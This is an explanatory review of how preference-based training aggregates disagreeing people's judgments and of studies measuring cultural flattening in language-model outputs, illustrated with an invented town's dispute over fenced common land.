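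Their own remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data, such as the rater's region, is affecting raters' choices. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version of their model attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves when trained on the helpfulness data, and 77% when trained on the harmlessness data. When it was trained on both together, without labels to tell them apart, the figure fell to 53%, a sign of the disagreement between the two sets of judgments. A developer could use this method to flag the fence question as contested, although someone would still have to decide what the chatbot should answer.

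### What Arrow's theorem shows

People sometimes cite a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, from *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), as proof that no fair way of combining preferences exists. The theorem is narrower than that. It concerns a finite group of at least two people and a set of at least three options. Each person ranks all the options, possibly with ties, and the rankings are consistent, so that anyone who puts a at least level with b, and b at least level with c, also puts a at least level with c. A rule must turn every possible combination of such rankings into one collective ranking of the same kind, and it must meet two conditions:

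- If everyone strictly prefers a to b, the collective ranking puts a strictly above b.
- The collective ranking of a and b depends only on how individuals rank a and b. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

In the theorem's standard modern form, any rule that meets all these requirements has a dictator, a person whose strict preference between any two options becomes the collective preference whatever everyone else wants.

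A voting rule can avoid having a dictator by giving up another of the theorem's requirements. Borda gives up independence, as the effect of adding z illustrates. The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where majority rule meets every requirement. It also assumes that the rule uses only rankings, so it doesn't exclude adding up people's welfare when differences in welfare can be compared between people. Because it is about one ranking for everybody, it doesn't rule out a chatbot that answers differently in different towns. It also doesn't imply that minorities in particular must lose.

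### Basic standards that a reward model can fail

Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions mathematically, often judge a rule by axioms, basic properties that any reasonable rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater ranks one answer above another, the reward model does too. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it does so.

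Ge and colleagues studied reward models that score each answer by multiplying its numerical features by weights and adding up the results. They proved that fitting the weights with the Bradley–Terry formula can violate both axioms, and so can a wide family of similar methods.

A model fitted to people's choices can contradict a preference they all share. The proof uses three clearly different answers and a near-copy of each. Two blocs of raters disagree about almost everything, but everyone prefers one near-copy, c′, to the original, c. The fitted model still scores c higher. All six scores depend on the same few weights, which are fitted to reduce the large errors on pairs that divide the blocs. Those weights happen to put c above c′, which adds almost no error because the two answers are so alike.

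More flexible scores do not remove the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to scores that are polynomials of the features, up to any fixed degree. If the comparisons cover the features evenly in every direction, Pareto optimality holds but majority consistency can still fail. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives each answer in the training data its own correction and calculates the smallest total correction that satisfies both axioms. New answers have no correction, so the paper also adjusts the shared weights to break the axioms less often. On a dataset of preferences from deliberation, this reduced violations by 16% compared with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

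Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both axioms. From the answers that the feature weights allow in first place, it picks the one that beats the most others by majority. It fills the remaining places the same way and never contradicts a unanimous preference. They stress that their results are theoretical, and they do not claim that the rule outperforms existing methods in practice.

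Meeting these axioms wouldn't help Region B. Majority consistency requires the reward model to rank x above y, because 53% of raters do. The axioms protect people from a model that ignores agreement among all or most of them, so an outvoted minority needs a different kind of protection.

### The cost in average welfare

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average welfare a training method can lose by relying on comparisons between answers. They assume that each person values each answer between 0 and 1, on a scale shared by everyone, and chooses between answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A number β, also the same for everyone, sets how reliably people pick the answer they value more. When β is 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 to them over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time.

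They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare that the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. In the worst case, even the best method delivers only about 40% of the welfare that a developer who could read people's minds would achieve.

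The proof relies on a minority with strong preferences, and the same construction works with the proportions in the fence example. Suppose 20% of people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while 80% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority's favourite has an average value of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. But with a β of 5, it wins almost exactly half its comparisons. The comparisons look like coin tosses, so a developer who sees only them can't tell which answer has the highest average value.

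Ordinary RLHF does worse than this minimum. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion is at least about β when β is large. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example in which pooling favours a tiny minority. Nearly all the comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model rarely gives, and the penalty prevents training from moving the model far towards it. Of the two remaining answers, training favours the one that a few people love, because it loses to the popular answer slightly less often. The large majority get no value from that answer but would have got some from the other. Averaging can therefore override a majority too, if developers compare answers that the model rarely gives.

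The same formula is also used to rank whole models. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors choose between two models' answers, fits a single Bradley–Terry model to everybody's votes. A council that buys a chatbot because it ranks first is relying on voters who may use chatbots for quite different purposes.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion. Instead of scoring answers, it looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. But when there are only two answers, it favours whichever is picked more often, so Region B still loses. The worst-case guarantee covers average welfare, so one group can get a poor result on one question.

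### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose MaxMin-RLHF, a method that considers each group separately. It first sorts raters into a chosen number of groups based on their picks, without using information about who they are. To do this, it gives each group its own reward model, assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their picks, refits the reward models, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Training then finds the group whose reward model currently gives the chatbot the lowest score and adjusts the chatbot to raise that score. It still penalizes the chatbot for moving away from the starting model.

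The researchers first tested this on film reviews with GPT-2, a small early language model. They generated preference data in which 80% favoured positive reviews and 20% short ones. A single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case because the two preferences were compatible, whereas no fence reply can satisfy both regions in the same way.

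The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the human raters. When one group had ten times as many raters as the other, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices with 71.6% accuracy and the minority's with 42%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then compared the trained chatbots with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, again with GPT-4 as judge. For this pair of groups, the chatbot trained on ten-to-one data won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% and 60%, respectively. In another pair of groups, a single reward model trained on six-to-one data did very slightly better for the majority than MaxMin-RLHF, but much worse for the minority. These results suggest that protecting a minority can leave the majority almost as well served, at least when GPT-4 simulates both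 groups. Disagreements between real groups, such as herders and city-dwellers, may be less clear-cut.

An average can also hide the damage when developers test a model. On a test set with the same ten-to-one mix, the skewed reward model would be right about 69% of the time, compared with about 67% for one trained on equal numbers from both groups. A developer looking only at the overall score would choose the skewed one. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that benchmarks hide failures towards minorities in this way, and that discarding examples on which raters disagree removes the cases that would reveal a conflict of values. The paper is a position paper with a small pilot, so it is more useful as a warning than as a measure of how common the problem is.

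MaxMin-RLHF gives no single result for the fence, because Bradley–Terry determines only the gap between two scores. To decide which region is worse off, somebody has to choose a zero point for each region's welfare. If zero is the reply a region likes less, Region A can gain at most 0.62 and Region B at most 2.94, so Region A counts as worse off until the chatbot gives x 83% of the time. If zero is each region's favourite reply, Region B can lose more, and the chatbot gives x only 17% of the time. The table shows the results of each rule, with the same starting model and, except under majority rule, a penalty weight of 0.05.

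| Rule | Basis of the decision | How often the model gives x |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | Log-odds of all picks together: +0.12 | 92% |
| Majority rule | 53% of picks for x | 100% |
| Average welfare | Weighted mean of the regions' gaps: −0.09 | 13% |
| MaxMin, zero at the less-liked reply | Smallest gain | 83% |
| MaxMin, zero midway between the replies | Smallest gain or largest loss | 50% |
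| MaxMin, zero at the favourite reply | Largest loss | 17% |

Majority rule needs no assumption about how much people care. Average welfare requires that gains and losses in welfare be comparable across people. MaxMin also requires that welfare levels be comparable, because it has to identify who is worse off. Here, the choice of zero on the welfare scales determines which region's preference is chosen.

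Another objection is that a small group can control the outcome. The MaxMin objective does not weight groups by size. If Region B made up 1% of raters instead of 20%, all three MaxMin results would stay the same. With zero set at the favourite reply, the chatbot would still give y 83% of the time. At 1%, both the pooled reward model and average welfare would clearly favour x. A group could also gain influence by exaggerating its dislike of an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

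On some questions, though, such as how the resident can appeal against the meeting's decision, a small group should prevail even if 99% of raters disagree. The case for protecting the worst-off is strong when they could lose something they have a right to, and much weaker when they only dislike an answer more intensely than others do. Neither the picks nor the reward models can show which of these is the case, so people have to decide which questions deserve this protection.

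### Guarantees for each group

These rules all give both regions the same mix of answers. If the chatbot can tell where a user lives, it could give x in Region A and y in Region B. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) provides guarantees for this case. Its method learns from one comparison per user and, with enough data, matches the best possible distortion for every group on a list at once. This holds even if the groups overlap. For example, a herder may also be a recent immigrant, so one answer has to serve as a response to a member of both groups.

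The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, which ignores groups. Coffee is a convenient subject because the ratings show how much each person likes each one, but developers rarely have such ratings for answers about land. People also tend to care more about who may fence off a meadow than about what their neighbours drink.

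The guarantee covers only groups that somebody listed before training and that the chatbot can recognise in use. It holds on average within each group, so it does not protect an internal minority, such as the people behind the 5% of picks in Region B that favour x, unless that minority is also listed. Guaranteeing the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users also takes about twenty times as many comparisons from the whole population as for one that makes up 20%. A town of a few thousand people makes up far less than 1% of a national chatbot's users.

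## What has been measured: cultural difference in model outputs

The fence example used invented regions and percentages. To find out whether models lose real differences, researchers need to compare model outputs with a record of what people in different places think. They mostly look for flattening, a loss of real differences between or within groups that makes outputs resemble one another more than the people do. Some have also found the opposite error, caricature, which makes groups look more different than they are.

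### Giving models a survey

Existing opinion surveys are the easiest record to use, because a researcher only has to put the same questions to a model. Santurkar and colleagues did this in 2023 with polls of Americans, in a dataset called OpinionQA. The same year, Durmus and colleagues released GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that combines questions from the polling organisation Pew and the World Values Survey, which researchers repeat in many countries. Tao and colleagues later compared OpenAI's GPT models with national survey results.

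*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) summarises some findings from this early work. GPT models leaned consistently towards "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy, but varied considerably between secular and traditional ones. Naming a country in the prompt brought the answers closer to the results for some countries, but made no difference or worsened the match for others. Models that seemed liberal on most subjects gave notably conservative answers about religion.

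Later tests examined whether models' answers differ by country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) scored several models' answers for different countries on six cultural dimensions. The scores for every country clustered near the middle of almost every scale, far from the survey values.

Developers might try to fix this by training a model on survey answers from many countries. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) tested that remedy in *Aligned but Flattened*, using six open-weight models, which anyone can download, with four to nine billion parameters. They gave each model the country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status of respondents from 14 countries, and asked it to answer 31 World Values Survey questions as those people would. They then trained the models on the answers of 20 other respondents per country and repeated the test.

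Two scores came from one measure of similarity. On a question with ordered options, the similarity of two answers is

1 − (distance between the answers) / (number of options − 1)

On other questions, similarity is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the real people. Diversity is the average dissimilarity between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both run from 0 to 100. The real respondents had a diversity of 37.9.

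Before training, the models' diversity ranged from 17.5 to 31.2. Training raised every model's alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points but cut its diversity to below 11. Leaving American and Australian respondents out of the training data didn't help, and lowered diversity further in four of the six models.

The alignment score encourages this. Suppose 60% of people in a country would answer yes to a question and 40% no, and nothing in their descriptions indicates who would say which. A model that always answers yes matches 60% of them. A model that answers yes 60% of the time and no 40%, as the people do, matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. On ordered questions, a middle answer is safe because it is never more than half the scale away from anyone's. The trained models gave both kinds of answer, the most popular and the middle. When people were asked how often they attended religious services,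 their answers spread over seven options and the most popular drew 39%, but the trained models mostly gave that one.

These were small models, and all the prompts were in English. Larger models might infer more from a description, but training them towards the same score would still reward the majority answer whenever the description left the right answer uncertain.

### When format matters more than country

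A survey score is only informative if it stays the same when someone asks the question in a slightly different way. Khan and colleagues asked five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They varied the format without changing the meaning of the questions, by reversing the order of the options and by switching between asking for the option's number and asking for its full text.

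With all answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Changes in format often moved a model's answers by more than that. Reversing the order of the options, so that "very important" came last instead of first, could therefore change which country a model appeared to be near.

Results also depend on which answers a model is allowed to give. An earlier study asked models to choose, for instance, between saving ten lives in the United States and ten in Nigeria, and concluded that models value lives differently by country. When Khan and colleagues let a model choose "indifferent", the main findings did not replicate. They also found that a model's agreement with a country on a few issues did not predict its agreement on others, and that models imitated national views erratically even with carefully optimised prompts.

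This is good reason to distrust any claim that a model "has" the values of a particular country. It casts less doubt on the finding that training flattens cultural differences, because Zhang, Xu and Zhang compared each model with itself before and after training, using the same questions and three paraphrases of each. A quirk of format could shift both scores, but it is unlikely to explain why scores fell in all six models.

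### Too little difference or too much

Standard accuracy scores compare a model's version of each country with the real country separately and then average the errors, so they can't show whether the model makes countries more or less alike than they really are. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this.

For each survey question, they take the share of people in each country who chose each option, then average these shares over the countries, counting every country equally. Next they calculate how far each country lies from that average, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure that is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and can rise to 1. The mean over all countries and questions is the cultural divergence, CD. The final score compares the model's divergence with the people's:

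CDP = CD(simulated people) / CD(real people)

A CDP below 100% indicates flattening, and one above 100% indicates caricature. For example, suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another agree that grazing land should stay in common ownership. If a model's simulated respondents agree 55% and 45% of the time, CDP is about 25%. If they agree 70% and 30% of the time, it is about 415%. The scores are not 50% and 200% because CDP changes roughly with the square of the gap between the two countries.

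Chae and colleagues simulated 300 respondents per country with each of four open-weight models. They used six questions from the World Values Survey in six countries and a 50-item personality test in three. The results depended heavily on how the prompt described the respondents.

| What the prompt gave the model | CDP across models and surveys |
|---|---|
| Only the country of birth and residence | 184–501% |
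| A one-line persona, expanded into a profile | 44–99% |
| A detailed profile of traits, beliefs and lifestyle | 14–59% |

The detailed profiles usually did best on ordinary accuracy, but in every test they also made the countries look most alike. This similarity may come partly from how the profiles were built. The researchers drew the traits from one list regardless of country, so simulated Kenyans and simulated Germans had much the same mix of personalities.

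A model that always gives the majority answer for a country can make either error. In the example above, it would turn 60% and 40% agreement into 100% and 0%, an extreme caricature that exaggerates the difference between the countries by flattening the differences within each. If the real figures were 60% and 80%, it would produce 100% for both countries, and the difference between them would disappear.

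Ordinary accuracy scores barely reflect these errors. When Chae and colleagues altered the real World Values Survey data so that every country had identical answers, the resulting error was only 9.3% of the typical error in the models' simulations. CDP also misses some errors, because it measures the size of the differences but not their direction. The score would not change if a model swapped Kenya's answers with Germany's.

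### Differences inside a country

CDP treats each country as one set of percentages, so a model can match the national figures exactly while being wrong about every group within the country. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that reverses the two still predicts 50% overall. If the groups were herding valleys and cities, and option A were keeping the meadows common, a national comparison would give this model a perfect score.

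*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) examines whether simulated respondents, which some companies sell as a substitute for human ones, properly represent social groups within the United States. The researchers recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 identities of race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then prompted four models, including GPT-4, to answer as a member of each group, and collected 100 answers per group and question.

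The way language models are trained gives reason to expect two problems. Training text rarely records who wrote it, so when a passage mentions "a blind person", the author may well be sighted. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which favours typical answers over unusual ones.

Both problems appeared. When the models were asked what life is like for a given group, their answers as people with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to that group's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 of 24 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for white people. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as someone with impaired vision, its response included "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The effect did not appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive or rephrased a message positively.

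On nearly every measure, the models' answers were also less varied than those of real members of the group. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 tended to cover only three. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, turned the answers into gibberish before they became as varied as people's. Prompting with a name typical of a group, instead of a label such as "Black woman", brought the answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups write themselves, but a difference remained.

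Wang and colleagues ran the models in mid-2023 and make no claim about systems whose training differs from the usual, for instance by linking text to its author's identity. Authorship is likely to matter for the town too, because most text that mentions herders is probably by people who have never kept cattle. A council that simulated its residents to save the cost of a consultation could therefore get outsiders' idea of them.

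### Answers that resemble one another

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examined how more than 70 models answer ordinary requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or suggesting ideas. The researchers chose 100 of these requests from real conversations in English and collected 50 answers to each one from every model. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The researchers then measured the similarity between lists, where 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction.

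When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same developer wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. In a separate test with 31,250 human judgments, reward models agreed less with people's average ratings when the raters were divided over an answer. A minority's view is most at stake in these cases.

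Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these similarities lack a proper point of comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look very high, but Jiang and colleagues themselves describe such pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer's team compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

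Nobody in this dispute has measured how varied people's own answers would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, a comparison people have made since Heraclitus. The team began collecting human answers online as a baseline but abandoned them because it suspected that most came from language models. Rewording the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés, made the answers measurably more varied but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

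Cultural flattening means that the output has lost a difference between groups, so sameness in metaphors alone doesn't show it. *MAKIEval* (2025) comes closer to measuring it by counting the different books, foods and other items that models mention for each country. In one English test about books and the United States, 499 of 500 answers named *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Asking in a country's own language raised the average diversity score from 23.6 to 26.5, with many exceptions. A chatbot in the local language may therefore help the town a little, but the council shouldn't count on it.

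### Choices too alike to reveal a preference

If a model's answers are all similar, people's choices between them reveal little about their preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) investigated this through Meta's survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant read 20 everyday requests in a local language and picked their favourite of four answers to each. Two answers took opposite positions on a scale of values, one was balanced, and one was the ordinary output of Meta's Llama model.

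The main scales came from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional, often religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. In every country, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but a substantial share fell towards each combination of extremes. This wide disagreement within countries is another reason not to treat a national average as a culture.

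The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, every model's answers fell almost entirely on the secular, self-expressive side. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers moved towards traditional and survival values.

Only 41% of participants had scores within the range that the models' English answers covered. The other 59% did not necessarily dislike the models' answers. The main analysis leaves out every case where a participant preferred the ordinary Llama answer. Another model, GPT-4o, labeled the values each answer expressed, and its labels matched human labels 80–91% of the time.

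The narrow range undermines the comparisons that reward models depend on. Suppose raters see four replies to the resident's question about her fence, and all four assume that she owns the meadow. A rater who would have sent her to the town meeting still has to pick one, and will be recorded as preferring a reply about deeds and permits. Recruiting more raters from regions with common land would not change this.

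The usual way to produce the four candidates is to run a model four times independently, which tends to yield four versions of its most likely answer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this by prompting one model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction that the answers should "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

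To test whether negatively correlated candidate answers help with training, the researchers took the requests from PRISM, an existing collection of people's choices between answers, and tried to train models towards each end of the two scales. With PRISM's original candidates, which came from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat the versions without fine-tuning only about half the time, as expected by chance. With negatively correlated candidates from a single model, they won around 70–90% of the time. The same judge model labelled the training data and scored the results, so these figures are better evidence that the choice of candidates matters than of how satisfied people would be. Meta used negatively correlated candidates to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people.

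The remedy takes little effort and addresses a real fault in how developers gather preferences. But it can only offer the variety that the model already has. A model may write both a religious and a secular reply to someone in mourning, because its training text is full of both. It may never propose the yearly meeting as an answer to the fence question unless someone from a place with such meetings writes that reply.

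### Effects on people who write with AI

Similar outputs matter more if people adopt them. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and then to write a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned participants to write alone or with suggestions from GPT-4o, which appeared in grey text and could be accepted with one key.

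The average similarity between an Indian's and an American's text on the same topic was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. AI moved Indians' writing toward unaided American writing more than it moved Americans' writing toward unaided Indian writing, although both effects were small. A simple classifier identified the writer's country correctly for 90.6% of unaided texts and 83.5% of aided ones. For the leave emails, which mention no festivals or dishes, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

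The model always suggested pizza or sushi first for a food and Christmas first for a festival. Indians who wrote about Diwali with AI tended to mention sweets and family gatherings, while those who wrote alone described the worship of Lakshmi and other rituals. Evidence that suggestions changed what people chose to write about is much weaker. Without AI, 13 of 24 Indians picked an Indian public figure, compared with 16 of 36 with AI. That gap could easily be chance in groups this small.

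The model supplied about half the words in each text that Indian participants wrote with its help, so some convergence was inevitable. The experiment didn't test whether participants wrote differently once the suggestions were gone. It also covered only a single session, one model from 2024, and people who already worked online in English. But Agarwal and colleagues did show, using a control group, that a tool can make people's writing less distinctive even when they are free to ignore it and most of them ignore most of its suggestions.

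### Evidence about public decisions

None of these studies examined how a model's output was used in a public decision. The closest is a hiring simulation by Khan and colleagues, in which models compared cover letters rewritten to sound, for example, individualist or collectivist. The models' choices were also unstable when the format changed. But a hiring choice affects one applicant at a time, and no human manager took part in the simulation.

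Officials who draft rules with the same chatbot could plausibly end up with similar rules, as Indian and American writers ended up with similar emails. But an ordinance passes through lawyers, hearings and a council vote, and any of them might restore what the draft left out. A direct test would compare ordinances drafted with and without a chatbot in many towns and check which ones lost provisions that suited local conditions. Similar rules alone would be weak evidence of a chatbot's influence, since towns copied one another's ordinances long before chatbots existed.

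There is also little evidence for places as small as a town. These studies compare countries or broad identity groups within the United States, and the World Values Survey test used 80 people per country. A measure such as CDP needs answers from people in each place to the same questions, and few towns have this data. The council could collect answers with a questionnaire at the yearly meeting, but it would hear only from the people who attend.

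## Models that carry more than one set of values

Even if every resident filled in the council's questionnaire, somebody would still have to decide how the chatbot should handle conflicting answers. Suppose the council is considering closing more streets to cars, and residents ask the chatbot whether that is a good idea. Wu and Bodhwani use much the same question in their survey of research on pluralism in AI, with invented figures in which half of the people want more car-free streets, 30% want them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep the current access.

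### Three ways to handle disagreement

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined three aims for a model that serves people with different values.

Overton pluralism means showing the range of views that people hold or regard as defensible on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. On the streets question, the chatbot would set out all three positions with the reasons for each.

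Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully reflects a specified perspective, group or set of values when asked to. A resident might ask what the town should do if access for people with limited mobility comes first. The chatbot would reason from that priority and probably recommend exemptions.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the reference population gives it. If 100 residents asked, about 50 would get a recommendation to close more streets, 30 to close them with exemptions, and 20 to change nothing.

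That last behaviour would work badly on the town's website, because two neighbours could ask the same question and get opposite advice by chance. Sorensen and colleagues mainly intend it for simulation, such as trying out a survey on a model before sending it to people. The full range of views is more useful to an undecided resident, though someone who has made up her mind may want help arguing her case to the council.

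The paper's definition of the Overton window could exclude the views of small minorities. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A few farmers who need the main street open when they move cattle may be too small a group to meet the second test. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people and setting a minimum level of support, so whoever sets that minimum decides whether the farmers' view appears. Setting it very low risks false balance, in which a view with almost no support gets as much space as the others. The paper suggests stating how much support each view has, but adds that the models of the time did this badly.

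### How to check each aim

Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures for Overton pluralism. Let H be the set of views that people support or regard as defensible, and M the set of views that the model gives:

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

Coverage and validity have the same numerator, the number of views that appear in both sets. Suppose the chatbot lists four options: more car-free streets, car-free streets with exemptions, a charge for driving into town, and a total ban on cars. Residents hold the first two and a third that the chatbot left out, keeping the current access. Coverage is 2 of the residents' 3 views, or 67%, and validity is 2 of the chatbot's 4, or 50%. A model could raise coverage to 100% by listing every option imaginable, but its validity would fall sharply.

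For distributional pluralism, the condition is

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y an answer and g the reference population. The left side is the probability that the model gives the answer, and the right side is the share of people in g who give it. One way to measure the gap is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sides across all answers. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common.

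The distance depends heavily on g. The survey's example of two equal groups, used earlier to warn about national averages, also applies to the town. Suppose half the residents live in the centre and half on outlying farms, and that 80% of those in the centre and 20% of those on farms want to close a certain street. Support across the town is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%. A model that swaps the two groups' levels of support predicts 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, which is also 50%. Its distance from the whole town is 0, but its distance from each half is 0.6.

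The distance between a model's answers and a group's can also be small when the model leaves out a minority view entirely. If 70% of a group choose one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third, and the model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

To test steering, researchers need to compare the model with real members of the group, because steering can change a model's answers without making them more faithful. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring how far the model's answers are from the group's, with and without steering, and subtracting the steered distance from the unsteered one. Suppose residents with limited mobility divide 20–60–20 over the three options for the streets. An unsteered model that matches the whole town, at 50–30–20, has a distance of 0.3 from them. When told to answer as a person with limited mobility,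 the model recommends exemptions every time, which increases the distance to 0.4. Exemptions are the group's most common choice, but the steered model represents the group less accurately because it leaves out the 40% who chose something else.

Research on these aims is uneven. Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works and found 29 that stated both an aim and whose judgments defined success. Only four of those 29 dealt with Overton pluralism, and none of the four checked a model against the views of a particular country or social group. The council therefore has little evidence on whether a chatbot covers the range of opinion in a town like its own.

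### A profile or examples in the prompt

The easiest way to steer a model is to describe a perspective in the prompt. The council could tell the chatbot to answer as a resident of an outlying farm, or paste in some of the farmers' questionnaire answers as examples. Neither changes the model itself, so the council can correct a mistake quickly by editing the prompt.

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, tested both approaches with two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama2-13B-chat, on the OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA surveys. They tried several wordings of the group description and kept whichever worked best. Descriptions brought the models' answers somewhat closer to the groups'. Examples of a group's answers made the match clearly worse than giving no information, perhaps because the models had rarely seen text in that format. Current models follow examples much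 better than these did, so the result for examples may be out of date, but it is a good reason to test a prompt before relying on it.

A description can be more effective if the model has also trained on local answers. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke trained one shared model on questions about values from China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka, with a different prompt for each country indicating whose values applied. Sri Lanka had only 203 training questions. The shared model answered 87.3% of the Sri Lankan test questions correctly, compared with 83.4% for a version with a component trained separately for that country. A place with little data can apparently benefit from training alongside others, as long as the prompt identifies which place each question concerns.

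However, all the Sri Lankan questions were in Sinhala. The prompt mentioned the country's Tamil, Muslim and Burgher communities, but the test accepted only one answer to each question. A high score therefore can't show whether the model would satisfy people in those communities who disagree with the accepted answer.

### Predicting a group's views from a few answers

Zhao, Dang and Grover's method, Group Preference Optimization (GPO), leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small second model that predicts what a group prefers. The small model is trained on survey results from many groups. The language model converts each question and answer option into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and the researchers pair that list with the share of the group that chose the option.

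In each round of training, the software picks a group at random and divides its survey questions into two sets. The small model receives the group's results for the first set, predicts its results for the second, and adjusts to reduce the error. After many rounds with different groups, the model learns how opinions tend to go together, so it can estimate a new group's views from a few of the group's answers without further training. A developer can then use these estimates like a reward model's scores, to train the language model or choose among its answers.

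The researchers tested GPO on groups it hadn't seen in training. With 15 or 20 examples per group, its predictions for American demographic groups scored 7.1% higher than those of the best alternative. That alternative fine-tuned the language model to learn from examples, using a small set of added weights, and took about 4.7 times as long to train. On 14 countries in GlobalOpinionQA, GPO beat the runner-up by 8.4%.

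The town could answer 15 questions at its yearly meeting, but GPO would predict the rest of its answers from patterns among the groups in its training data. If people elsewhere who favour common land also tend to favour car-free streets, it may predict that the herders do too, even though they need to drive to their animals. The method is likely to be least reliable for communities that combine opinions in unusual ways, which also have the most to lose from a wrong prediction.

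Zhao and colleagues tested only multiple-choice surveys in English, so their results provide little evidence of how well a chatbot would write a whole answer for a group. They also warn that the method would match a group's harmful preferences as readily as any others.

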